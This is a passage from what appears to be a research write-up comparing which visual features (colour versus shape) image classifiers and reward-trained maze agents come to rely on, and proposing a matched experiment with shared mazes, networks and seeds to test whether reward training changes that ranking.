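Like classifiers, agents seem to come to favour some features over others when several lead to the same reward, and a feature that already works can keep an agent from learning another. The ranking of features has not carried over reliably from classifiers to agents. Classifiers preferred colour to shape in Scimeca and colleagues' images, while agents appeared to prefer colour in one maze and usually preferred shape in another. These experiments also differed in their images and networks, so they can't show whether training by reward changes the ranking.

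A matched experiment could use Brown and Young's mazes and network. One group of agents would learn from rewards, as before. For each agent, the experimenters would train a second network, starting from the same weights, on the images the agent saw, labelling each image with the first move of a shortest path to the goal. They would then test both on the same 276 pairings, with at least ten random seeds for each goal.

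If the classifiers and agents ranked the features in the same way, designers could predict an agent's likely proxies by training a classifier on labelled images from the agent's own environment, though not by looking up which features ImageNet classifiers prefer. If the rankings differed consistently, the cause would have to be the reward or the way the agent learns from it, since both groups would use the same images and network. If the rankings varied as much between seeds as between groups, neither group's ranking would be consistent enough to predict the other's. Training both groups on a second goal, with labels for the classifiers and rewards for the agents, would show whether early preferences last longer in agents.
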